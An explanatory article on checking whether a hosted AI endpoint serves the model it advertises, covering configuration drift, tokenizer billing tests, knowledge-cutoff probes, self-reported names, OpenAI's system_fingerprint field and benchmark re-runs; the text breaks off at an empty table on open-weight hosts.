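# Verifying an AI model's identity against published data about it

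## What is being checked when a model's identity is checked

Model identity verification checks whether the AI model that answers under a given name is the model its developer has described under that name. Most people use large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, over a network. They send text to an endpoint, the network address of a service that answers under a model's name, and receive text back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine its answers, usually stay on the provider's machines.

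A user who pays for a named model sees the answers, the bill and the name. The provider could be running the model it advertises, a compressed copy of it, last year's version or a cheaper model from another company, and the text would look much the same in each case. The claimed model is the one the service names, and the served model is the one that produces the answers. The user can compare the answers with the published record, which is everything publicly released about the claimed model, including its specifications, test scores, recorded outputs and, for some models, weights.

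Before she compares anything, she has to decide what would count as the same model.

### Levels of identity

A claim that two models are the same can refer to their family, meaning one developer's line of models, such as Anthropic's Claude, or to their version, such as Claude Fable 5 rather than Claude Fable 5.1. A more specific claim can refer to the checkpoint, which is one fixed set of weights saved at one point in training. A developer saves many checkpoints before a release. A claim can also cover the serving configuration, which is everything besides the weights that shapes the answers: numerical precision, sampling settings (how much chance enters into the choice of each word), the system prompt (standing instructions the provider places before the user's text), filters, routing and software. Finally, a claim can be limited to a single request, because a service can send one question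 to one model and the next to another.

Evidence for one level does not settle the next. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) make this point about services that supply the model inside a coding agent, a program that edits and tests software on its own. They recorded how 24 models behave on a few coding tasks and then tried to recognise those models again. When every model under test was one they had recorded, their method named the right one in 91 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on the agent software. When they added unrecorded models from the same families, balanced accuracy (an average that gives each group of cases equal weight) was about 80 per cent. The two figures measure different tasks. A suspicious customer faces the second, in which a sibling of the claimed model can share many of its habits.

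Matching weights do not establish the serving configuration either. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, calls them "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". The accompanying *System Card* (2026) is more exact, describing two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted organisations for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Despite the identical weights, the two services treat some requests differently. When Fable's filters catch a request for, say, a working software exploit, one of Anthropic's Opus models can take over the answer.

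The difference appears in the published scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 command-line tasks in engineering and science, Anthropic measured 60.9 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8 per cent for Fable 5.1, with a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points on each score. If the runs are independent, the gap is about twice its standard error, so chance may account for some of it. Claude Opus 5, a different model, scored 52.3 per cent, which is closer to Fable 5.1's score than Mythos 5.1's is, even though Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights.

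Even the name "Mythos 5.1" covers more than one configuration. Anthropic describes it in one passage of the card as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. For one behavioural audit, Anthropic ran it with every filter on except those for cybersecurity. Customers in the life sciences programme get relaxed biology filters, with the other filters still in place.

Identifying the model that answered a single request requires evidence about that request. Anthropic ran one set of coding tests on an internal Fable 5.1 endpoint with the filters on and Opus 5 as the fallback. Opus 5 completed at least one turn in 72 per cent of the episodes, but it completed under 1 per cent of all turns. An observer who sampled turns at random would have seen almost only Fable 5.1, even though most of the finished programs contained some work by Opus 5. Anthropic disclosed this arrangement,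 but a provider that secretly answered some requests with another model (partial substitution) would leave a similar trace.

### Names that resolve to configurations

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) treat a model's name as an identifier i that resolves to a configuration s, as a web address resolves to a page. They write this as r(i; c) = s, where c is the context of the request, meaning its time, user, region, account tier and path through the provider's network. The configuration includes the weights, prompts, filters, settings, serving software and hardware, so far as they can affect the behaviour being evaluated. A resolution is stable over a set of contexts C if the name resolves to the same s in every one of them.

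A model's name can be stable for a week but not over a year, or stable in one country while the provider tests a new filter in another. Ristea and Mavroudis compare model names with the names in Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code. A Git branch is a name that moves forward with the work. A tag marks a fixed point by convention, though someone can move it. A commit hash is a number computed from the content, so changed content gets a different hash. Names of hosted models look like tags or hashes, especially when they carry a date, but often behave like branches. OpenAI returns an identifier with some answers to mark the configuration behind them, but Ristea and Mavroudis found it changing constantly, even under dated names.

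They therefore distinguish between bound and unbound claims. A claim about a system is bound for use in contexts C if the name in it resolves to the same configuration throughout C. Otherwise it is unbound. Anyone who states that "model M has property P" is asserting both that somebody evaluated some configuration and found P, and that later users of the name M will reach that configuration. The first assertion can be true even when the second is false.

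Suppose a research group tests a hosted model in March. It sends 1,000 harmful requests to the endpoint under the name M and counts 970 refusals. The provider then retrains a filter and shortens the system prompt as ordinary maintenance, but keeps the name. In June a hospital relies on the March figure when it builds a service for patients on M. Because r(M; March) and r(M; June) are different configurations, the claim that M refuses 97 per cent of such requests is unbound for the hospital. The claim is still correct about the March configuration, but the hospital has no way to reach that system.

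If the hospital repeats the test and counts 900 refusals, it cannot tell whether the March group made a mistake, its own method differs from theirs, or the system changed. If it counts 970 again, the reassurance comes from the June test, and the March result has contributed little beyond the list of questions.

Some developers promise stability. In developer documentation from May 2026, Anthropic stated that for the 4.6 generation of Claude and later, each model ID maps to one fixed snapshot, and that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing ID. (For earlier models, a short alias points to the most recent dated snapshot.) Yet the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 changed while its name stayed the same. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had withdrawn a covert limit on the model's use for AI research soon after the model's release. By September, according to Anthropic,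 new biology filters on Fable 5 intervened 85 per cent less often on harmless elementary biology and medical questions than the filters used at launch. These changes are consistent with Anthropic's promise if "configuration" excludes the filters, a narrower sense than Ristea and Mavroudis's. The narrower sense is not much help to a user with a question about virology, because in August Anthropic was still sending such requests to Opus 5, so the filter determined which model answered.

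### What the published record contains

The parts of the record come from different hands, and each part describes the model at a different level.

| Part of the record | Who issues it | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specifications: model ID, context length, price, knowledge cutoff | The developer; resellers for their own services | The version on offer when the page was current |
| Model card or system card | The developer | Particular checkpoints and configurations, mostly before release |
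| Benchmark scores | The developer, benchmark maintainers, outside testers | One configuration, with one set of test software and settings |
| Recorded outputs | Researchers, leaderboards, users | Whatever the endpoint served on the day |
| Weights | The developer, for open-weight models only | One checkpoint exactly, without the provider's serving configuration |

For a closed model, a system card is the most informative of these, but it is also the easiest to misread because one card can describe several systems. Anthropic ran the evaluations in the 5.1 card on the final snapshots, except where noted. An analysis of the model's internal workings used an early snapshot, and some tests of dangerous capabilities used a "helpful-only" variant without safeguards. The main results table puts Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in one column. A reader has to find out which system produced a number before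 checking a service against it.

Scores also depend on things outside the model. Anthropic measured Claude Fable 5 at 42.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while the public leaderboard gives 44.5, and Anthropic attributes the difference to noise. DRACO, a benchmark of research questions, originally used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to grade the answers. That model is no longer available, so Anthropic graded with Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones, since changing the grader can move them by 10 to 25 points. Some published scores can therefore become impossible to reproduce exactly, even when the model under test has not changed.

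The law adds little to the public record about a model. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to document a model's architecture, training processes and data governance, and to assess risks where a model has high-risk uses or poses systemic risk. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers to assess systemic risks, to demonstrate that they followed safety standards, and to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". Customers cannot check a model against documentation that a company keeps for a regulator. A duty to disclose modifications is more useful to them, but how useful depends on what counts as substantial, and a retrained filter may not qualify.

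Anthropic reports that European rules required it to put a watermark, an invisible statistical pattern, into text from models released after 2 August 2026, and to provide a way to detect it. Anthropic says the watermark indicates how likely it is that Claude had a part in writing a text, which is more direct evidence about the model family. So far, only eligible organisations such as regulators, journalists and researchers can use the detector.

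### Three starting points for a comparison

A check also needs a reference, a trusted source of the claimed model's behaviour. Released weights are the best reference because the verifier can run them on her own machine, ask any question as often as she likes, and know every setting. But she does not know which settings the provider uses, so a difference between the provider's answers and hers may come from those settings rather than from a different model.

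For a closed model, the usual reference is a trusted live endpoint, most often the developer's own. The verifier can still ask it new questions, but she pays for each answer and has to trust the developer about which model is served under that name. The endpoint can also change over time. If she samples the developer's endpoint in March and a reseller's in June, a difference may mean only that the developer changed something in April, so it is better to query both within the same few hours.

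In the third case, the verifier has only stored data. This happens when the developer has retired the model, or when the question concerns a configuration that no longer runs, as with the hospital in June. Stored answers do not change, but the verifier can compare only on the questions that somebody thought to ask at the time, and she cannot recover the system prompt or the sampling settings if that person did not write them down. A fingerprint is a stored pattern of answers to chosen questions by which a model can be recognised, and it can be prepared in advance. Wang and colleagues collect behaviour from a source they trust, freeze it, and measure later services against the frozen copy. If the source was mislabelled on the day of collection, every later comparison will contain the same error.

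### The vocabulary of testing

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so even two samples from the same model differ. A verifier therefore has to test whether the samples she compares differ by more than chance would explain. Her null hypothesis, the assumption she tries to refute, is that the endpoint serves the claimed model. The false-alarm rate is the probability that her test flags an endpoint that does serve the claimed model, and power is the probability that it flags one that does not.

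Suppose, for example, that the claimed model picks heads half the time when asked to choose heads or tails. The verifier asks the endpoint 100 times and raises the alarm if heads comes up fewer than 40 or more than 60 times. The false-alarm rate is then about 3.5 per cent. If the endpoint is serving a different model that picks heads 60 per cent of the time, the test detects it in only 46 per cent of attempts. With 1,000 questions and an alarm outside the range 467 to 533, the false-alarm rate hardly changes, and the test detects that model practically always. It would still miss a model that picks heads 51 per cent of the time in about 93 per cent of attempts.

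So far the null hypothesis has been a single exact pattern of behaviour, but a provider can legitimately serve the same model in different ways. Suppose a provider rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory, which the verifier is willing to accept, and this moves the share of heads from 50 to 54 per cent. The 1,000-question test now flags an honest provider two times in three. The verifier needs a composite null, the hypothesis that the endpoint serves the claimed model under any one of several legitimate serving configurations, and a test whose false-alarm rate stays low for all of them. Here she can raise the upper limit from 533 to 569, which keeps false alarms to about 3 per cent in the worse of the two cases. The higher limit reduces the test's power, so its chance of detecting a substitute that picks heads 56 per cent of the time falls from about 95 per cent to about 27.

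The tester has to decide what the claim covers, and therefore which configurations belong in the composite null, because statistics cannot determine this. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace models and their outputs, lists rounding, prompt changes, fine-tuning (further training) and distillation (training a new, often smaller model on the original's outputs) among legitimate adaptations. That makes sense for an owner who wants to recognise descendants of her own model, but a customer who paid for the original and received a distilled copy would call it a substitution.

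A test that finds no difference does not prove that there is none. It may have lacked the power to detect one, just as 1,000 questions were too few to detect the model that answers heads 51 per cent of the time. The result also applies only to the behaviour sampled, since two models that agree on coin tosses can still differ on drug doses. After 500 heads in 1,000, the verifier can report only that the endpoint's share of heads probably lies within about three points of one half.

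Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider who wants to pass the check and can recognise the verifier's questions can tune a different configuration to give the expected answers, and that more questions of the same kind will not expose it. Wang and colleagues therefore let their method conclude that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves the matter unknown, and they do not treat support as proof that two models share weights.

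## Checking specifications, metadata and the model's own statements

The easiest checks compare an endpoint with the developer's documentation: how much text the model accepts and can write, which settings and kinds of input it takes, when its training data end, and how it divides text into tokens (word fragments). The results are easy to misread because a provider can change several of these properties without changing the model's weights.

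When an endpoint's abilities differ from those documented, an unexplained extra ability is better evidence of a different model than a missing one. A provider can restrict any model to save memory or money, but it cannot easily make a fixed set of weights do something the model's training never covered.

### Limits, settings and input types

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one request. To test it, the verifier puts a random code near the beginning of a long text, asks for it at the end, and lengthens the text until the endpoint returns an error or a wrong code. She needs the code because some services silently drop the oldest part of an over-long text. If the documentation gives 200,000 tokens and the endpoint fails above 32,000, she is not getting the advertised configuration, but the weights may still be the right ones, running on machines with too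 little memory for the full window. Success far beyond the documented limit is harder to explain, although providers can extend the window of some models by changing how those models encode positions in a text. A match is weak evidence of identity, because many models share the same limits and a reseller can enforce any limit in its own software.

She tests the output limit by asking the endpoint to count upwards from one, allowing the longest answer the documentation permits, and noting where the text breaks off. Services usually return a reason for stopping, which shows whether the limit cut the answer off or the model ended it. The provider sets this limit, so a limit lower than the documented one rules out the documented configuration but not the claimed weights. Any model that can write long answers could match the documented limit.

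Parameters are the settings a caller sends with a request, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The verifier sends a forbidden value and checks for the documented error. She then sends permitted values and checks that they have an effect, since a service can accept a setting and ignore it. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, includes a parameter check in its tests of other companies that host them. Getting the documented error shows only that the software follows the same rules. If the error differs, different software handled the request, but a reseller's gateway alone can cause this. If the endpoint can return token probabilities, she can learn much more from them, including one of the model's internal dimensions.

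To test whether an endpoint can process pictures, a tester can send one of coloured shapes in a random arrangement and ask where each shape is. If the endpoint rejects pictures that the claimed model accepts, the provider may have left out the component that processes them. If an endpoint sold as a text-only model describes the arrangement correctly, another model has processed the picture, though the claimed model may still have written the answer from that model's description. If the claimed model does accept pictures, a correct answer doesn't rule out other models that also accept them.

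### Counting tokens

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Different model families usually have different tokenizers, so the same paragraph can come to 100 tokens for one model and 120 for another. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs, and most services report how many input tokens they charged for. The verifier can therefore count the tokens in her own message and compare the result with the bill. The figures in this example are invented:

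| Tokens under the published tokenizer | Billed by endpoint A | Surplus at A | Billed by endpoint B | Surplus at B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 17 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| 100 | 107 | 7 | 121 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1,007 | 7 | 1,201 | 201 |

If n is the published token count, endpoint A bills n + 7 tokens and endpoint B bills 1.2n + 1. Endpoint A's constant surplus is consistent with a short hidden prompt or a chat template, which marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Added text of fixed length cannot explain endpoint B's factor of 1.2, because it would add the same number of tokens to every message. Either endpoint B uses another tokenizer, which splits these texts into about a fifth more tokens, or the provider has altered the bill. To tell which, the verifier can repeat the test with program code, Chinese text and long numbers. Another tokenizer would probably give a different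 ratio for each kind of text, whereas a multiplier in the billing software would give 1.2 every time.

In short messages, the extra tokens from a different tokenizer can look like a small added prompt, because their growth with message length is hard to see. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent three short messages to an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. The endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens, while other hosts of Maverick billed 15, 40 and 21. The surpluses of 5, 3 and 3 came from the difference between two tokenizers, since hosts of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, billed exactly 20, 43 and 24 for the same messages.

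Comparing token counts across hosts of the same model, as Parikh did, also cancels out the chat template if the hosts share it. Any remaining difference comes from added text or a changed template. One endpoint selling Kimi K2.5 billed 19 more tokens than its peers, but only one more when the caller supplied a system prompt. This suggests that the endpoint adds a default prompt, which the caller's prompt replaces. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses token counts to detect prompts that providers insert.

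The billed token count can omit added text. When Parikh asked models for the date without supplying it, GPT-5.5 and three other OpenAI models answered correctly, although each was billed for only 11 input tokens. GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models were also billed for 11 tokens but did not give the correct date. The first four must have received the date through something the count left out.

Matching token counts cannot distinguish between models that share a tokenizer. Mistral's own service bills the same 21, 45 and 26 tokens for Mistral Small 3.2 and the later Mistral Small 2603. The verifier also relies on the provider to report the counts. A provider that has substituted a model could run the claimed model's public tokenizer on every message and bill for that number of tokens. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that per-token billing is hard to audit by design, because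 providers hide the model, the tokenizer and the computation, and auditors can only check the provider's reports for consistency.

Input token counts are a better test than output token counts. A published tokenizer normally splits a given input in one way, but a model can produce the same output text from different sequences of tokens. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the model writes "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens and the provider charges for seven, though the user sees the same text either way.

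### Dating the training data

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data end. The verifier can test it by turning web search off, asking about events with known dates, and looking for the date after which the correct answers stop.

The point where a model's knowledge ends often differs from the cutoff date in its documentation. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) calls this point the effective cutoff and estimates it for individual sources in the training data by testing a model on successive versions of each source. It found that the reported and effective cutoffs often differ drastically, and that one model can have different effective cutoffs for different sources. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) summarises the causes identified in *Dated Data*. New collections of web pages contain a lot of old material, and the software that removes duplicates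 misses some copies. A model whose data run to 2023 may therefore have seen the 2020 version of an article many more times than the latest one.

The 2024 method needs token probabilities, which many closed services don't provide. Pęzik and colleagues built a test that needs only a model's answers. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions, and selected 1,713 by hand, discarding those that a model could answer without seeing the news. One question was about who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The model that drafted the questions also graded every answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. An algorithm then searched the grades in date order for lasting drops in the average.

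| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff given by the model when asked | Drops in the grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
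| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

The test works as hoped for Grok-4. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in early 2023 and to 0.05 at the end of 2024. Pęzik and colleagues tentatively attribute the two drops to separate phases of training. GPT-OSS-120B's only drop came ten months before its stated cutoff. The two Llama models are different releases but show the same pattern, so this test could not distinguish them.

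Refusals also make the boundary harder to locate. Developers can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if its training data contain the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 per cent of questions about events after its second drop, and outside testers can't easily tell how many of those it could have answered.

Newer models have the same problem with stated dates. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how language models generate research ideas, lists a cutoff of about May 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, based on DeepSeek's statement about some of its training data. It also cites a behavioural audit by Jia that puts the effective cutoff at July 2025. *Re-Search* lists June 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, a month earlier than the date in *LLMLagBench*.

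Putting the same questions to the endpoint and to a reference copy of the claimed model is safer than relying on the documented cutoff date. If there is no reference copy, correct answers about events after the cutoff are stronger evidence than ignorance of events before it. An open-weight model cannot have learned about events that happened after its weights were released. If an endpoint repeatedly answers questions about such events correctly, it is serving newer weights, searching the web, or supplying recent news in a hidden prompt. A few correct answers are not enough. In one case Pęzik and colleagues examined, a model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, which they attribute to lucky guesses and grading errors.

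### Asking the model its name

Language models are as unreliable about their names as about their cutoffs. A model generates its name like any other text, from patterns learned in training and the instructions it is given. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, explain that unless a developer trains a model to give its own name, the model may draw on its early training data, which mention many other models. Some developers also train on answers from other companies' models, and those answers can include the other models' names. Instructions can override what a model learned in training. A model told to play a character will often give the character's name, and a reseller can put the claimed model's name in a hidden system prompt.

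In the most detailed recent measurement, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026, *CAPTA*) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each through their APIs and sorted the 250 answers by hand.

| Answer | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact model | 20 | 8.0% |
| Right generation or series only | 32 | 12.8% |
| Right company or family only | 109 | 43.6% |
| Wrong model from the right company | 26 | 10.4% |
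| Another company's model | 63 | 25.2% |

All 20 exact answers came from two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3. A consistent answer can still be wrong: DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave its name as "gpt-4o-mini" and Claude Sonnet 5 gave its name as "GPT-5" all ten times each was asked. Yan and colleagues assumed that each request reached the model it named. If a service had used a different model, their table would count that model's correct answer as an error.

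Other studies find confusion in about a quarter of models, though they count it differently. Li and colleagues put up to 77 questions to each of 27 models, stopped at the first confused answer, and classed 7 models as confused. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed another developer. Five of them named OpenAI, and the study suggests that text from the leading laboratories dominates the data used for later training. Li and colleagues compared the word patterns of the confused models, found them distinct, and concluded that the wrong names were invented rather than a sign of copying. The distinct patterns are evidence against one company running another's model, but they do not rule out training on another model's answers, which could pass on the name without making the two models write alike.

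Some models are better at identifying themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. None gave its exact name, but they named the right family in 314 trials, gave confused answers in four and refused to answer in two. These answers would help a customer who suspects they are being served another company's model, but not one who suspects an older version from the same company.

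A developer can also set a model's answer about its identity in advance. iFlytek's Spark had drawn suspicion when it appeared to tell users that OpenAI had made it. By the time Li and colleagues tested it, it answered every identity question with the same statement of its own name and maker. *STEMMA* (2026) tested prompts designed to unsettle a model's account of itself. These prompts led some models to claim another maker, mostly Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

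A self-reported name is more useful when the verifier compares it with the name a reference copy gives. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash normally answers "gpt-4o-mini", the same answer is expected from an endpoint sold as that model. Two of three answers from the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick gave the model's name as Gemma 4. Answers from two other Maverick hosts named Llama and Meta every time. Together with the token counts, this supported Parikh's conclusion that the endpoint served Gemma 4. Replies from another endpoint, sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash, named DeepSeek, but the visible reasoning included an instruction describing the model as trained by Google. The token counts matched DeepSeek's tokenizer plus a fixed surplus. Parikh left that case unresolved because models often output instructions they were never given.

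### The system_fingerprint field

Services also attach metadata to their answers, usually including the model's name. The service fills in that field itself, so a reseller can write whatever name it has advertised. OpenAI returns a more specific identifier with some answers, a short code called system_fingerprint, and advises developers in its documentation to treat a change in the code as a sign that the system has changed. If the code worked as a stable reference, a researcher could record it with a test result and later check whether the same configuration was still in use.

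Ristea and Mavroudis tested this on six model names, two general and four dated, between 11 March and 10 May 2026. For each measurement, they sent 100 identical requests to one name, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random choices). They used one account and one network address in the United States throughout, so any variation in the code had to come from OpenAI's side. They collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 for each name.

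| Model name | Share of the commonest code | Different codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, general name | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 version | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, general name | 7.2% | 223 |

For all six model names, the code changed too often to serve as a reference. Even for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the most stable of the six, two answers picked at random from the two months would share a code at most 18.8 per cent of the time. A customer who treated any difference between two codes as a warning would get a false alarm in at least 81 per cent of comparisons if OpenAI had changed nothing that mattered to her.

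The codes are not random, however. The general name gpt-4o and the August 2024 version shared 121 codes, which fits OpenAI's statement that the general name pointed to that version. gpt-4.1 and its dated version shared 156 codes. The May and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o shared no codes with each other or with any other name in the survey. During those two months, someone with a list of known codes could have recognised either version from a single code.

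A change in the code is harder to interpret, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what goes into it. Two codes might stand for different weights, different software, or the same model on two groups of machines. The survey shows that the field cannot link a test result to one configuration, but not that the models' behaviour changed every time the code did.

OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer API. Where the field still appears, a reseller passing on OpenAI's answers could alter it or copy an old value into it, because it has no signature that a customer could check.

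## Re-running published benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish scores on many benchmarks when they release a model, so a customer can run one of the same tests on the endpoint she pays for and compare the results. A reseller can easily copy a name or a code into a reply, but its endpoint has to answer the questions to reproduce a score.

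### Reproducing the test

The verifier needs the same version of the questions that the developer used. She also has to match the wording around each question, any tools such as web search, the sampling settings, the maximum answer length and the scoring rule. For multiple-choice questions, the scoring rule is usually a short program that finds the chosen letter in the answer. For open questions, it is often another language model that compares the answer with the correct one. AISBench's *Reproducing Dataset Evaluation Results from Large Language Model (LLM) Papers (Technical Reports)*, a guide to one evaluation tool, uses DeepSeek R1's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as its example. It lists the output length, post-processing parameters, prompt and method of answer extraction among the details that must match the developer's report.

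A mismatch in any of these can change the score even if the weights are the same. For example, an answer that the length limit cuts off counts as wrong. If a reasoning model exceeds the limit on 10 per cent of the questions and would have got half of those right, its score drops by five percentage points.

Published descriptions can leave out such details, so the verifier should first test her set-up on a trusted copy of the model. If the published score is 80 per cent and the trusted copy scores 74, her set-up differs somehow from the developer's, and she should compare the endpoint's score with 74 rather than 80.

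### How far apart chance can put two scores

If the claimed model scores 80 per cent on 500 questions drawn at random from a large pool, another 500 from the pool would give a slightly different score. The standard error from this sampling is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. In this example it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points.

A verifier who re-runs the same 500 questions faces a smaller error, because only the model's answers can vary. Suppose the model gets 350 of the questions right every time, 50 wrong every time, and 100 right half the time. Its expected score is still 80 per cent. Each of the 100 uncertain questions adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance of the number of correct answers, so the total variance is 25 and the standard error is 5 questions, or 1.0 point. If the published score also comes from a single run, the difference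 between the two runs has a standard error of √2 × 1.0 = 1.4 points, and a gap must exceed about 2.8 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

Smaller gaps take many more answers. To detect a gap d from a fixed score p with 80 per cent power, at the 5 per cent level, the verifier needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d²

freshly drawn questions. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. For a 2-point gap from 80 per cent, this comes to 7.84 × 0.16/0.0004, or about 3,100 questions. If the 80 per cent is itself an estimate from a fresh sample of the same size, each side needs about 6,300.

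Repeating a fixed set of questions takes fewer answers. If the verifier runs the 500 questions above four times on the endpoint and four times on a reference, for 2,000 answers on each side, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.7 points. That is small enough to detect a 2-point gap with 80 per cent power. The result applies only to those 500 questions, but a difference on them still shows that the endpoint and the reference differ.

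If a verifier compares only the total scores, some substitutes will escape detection however often she repeats the test. For example, a substitute might always fail 50 of the 350 questions that the claimed model always gets right, and always pass the 50 that the claimed model always gets wrong. Both models would score 80 per cent. A question-by-question comparison would expose the substitute in one run, because its results on those 100 questions would be the opposite of the claimed model's. A published total does not allow this comparison, but a verifier with a reference can record the individual results herself.

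### Different models with the same score

OpenAI's September 2026 results table for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, lists both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the test can do little to tell the models apart.

Models can also tie well below the maximum. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran its own tests on four models from three companies. Some of the results were:

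| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |

If a provider sold DeepSeek V4 Pro but served GPT-5.4 mini, its score would match the expected one exactly on FrontierScience and miss it by one point on SWE-Bench Verified. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the two models' scores differ by 3 points, or about six questions. CAISI also combined its results into one ability rating for each model, and the 95 per cent intervals for these two models overlap.

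A verifier who suspects a particular substitute can choose the test on which the two models differ most. PortBench is the best of these five for telling GPT-5.5 from DeepSeek V4 Pro, because their scores differ by 34 points. By the formula above, fewer than 20 freshly drawn tasks would be enough to detect a gap that large. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, differ by no more than three points on any test in the table.

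One model can also have two very different scores on the same benchmark. On a single day in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent and at 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. It used two different harnesses, the software that presents the tasks to the model and manages what the model can see of its earlier steps. The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats all providers alike, and the higher one from a harness with context-management features that OpenAI designed. A customer who ran the Standard harness and compared her result with the higher score would find a 37-point gap even if the provider were serving the model it advertised. A published score can also belong to a different variant from the one the developer released, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick's entry on a public leaderboard.

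### Refusal rates and other behaviour

System cards also report how often a model behaves in certain ways, such as refusing harmful requests or mistakenly refusing harmless ones. These rates can distinguish models that score similarly on capability tests. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models CAISI used for comparison.

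To repeat a refusal-rate measurement, an outsider needs the requests, the rule for what counts as a refusal, and the configuration tested, but usually lacks at least one of these. Developers have good reason to keep the harmful requests private, since anyone who had them could train a model to refuse exactly those. Model cards often describe only part of the configuration, and a customer may be unable to recreate it, as with the partly filtered Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic audited. A host of an open-weight model can also add its own filter, so its refusal rate can differ from the developer's even if it serves the right weights.

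The grader can also produce a gap. Suppose the endpoint refuses 95 per cent of the requests, as the card reports, but the verifier's grading model misclassifies one refusal in 20 as an answer. The verifier will then measure a refusal rate of about 90 per cent.

Rare behaviour is difficult to check even with the original materials. If a model does something once in 1,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will find no cases 37 per cent of the time. If a model does it three times as often, the same test will still find no cases 5 per cent of the time.

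The verifier can avoid most of these problems by comparing the reseller's endpoint with the developer's instead of with the card's figure. She writes 1,000 harmless requests, sends them to both, and grades all the answers the same way. Her rates will probably not match the card's, but her choice of requests and her grader's errors affect both endpoints. If the developer's endpoint refuses 60 of the requests and the reseller's refuses 100, the difference is more than three standard errors. The reseller is then serving different weights or a different configuration, though the count alone does not show which.

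### Comparing the hosts of an open-weight model

Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so a tester can run the same benchmark on all their endpoints. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models and services, did this for gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, soon after OpenAI released the model. It ran AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, 32 times on each endpoint. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores and the changes five days later.

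| Provider | 15 August | 20 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
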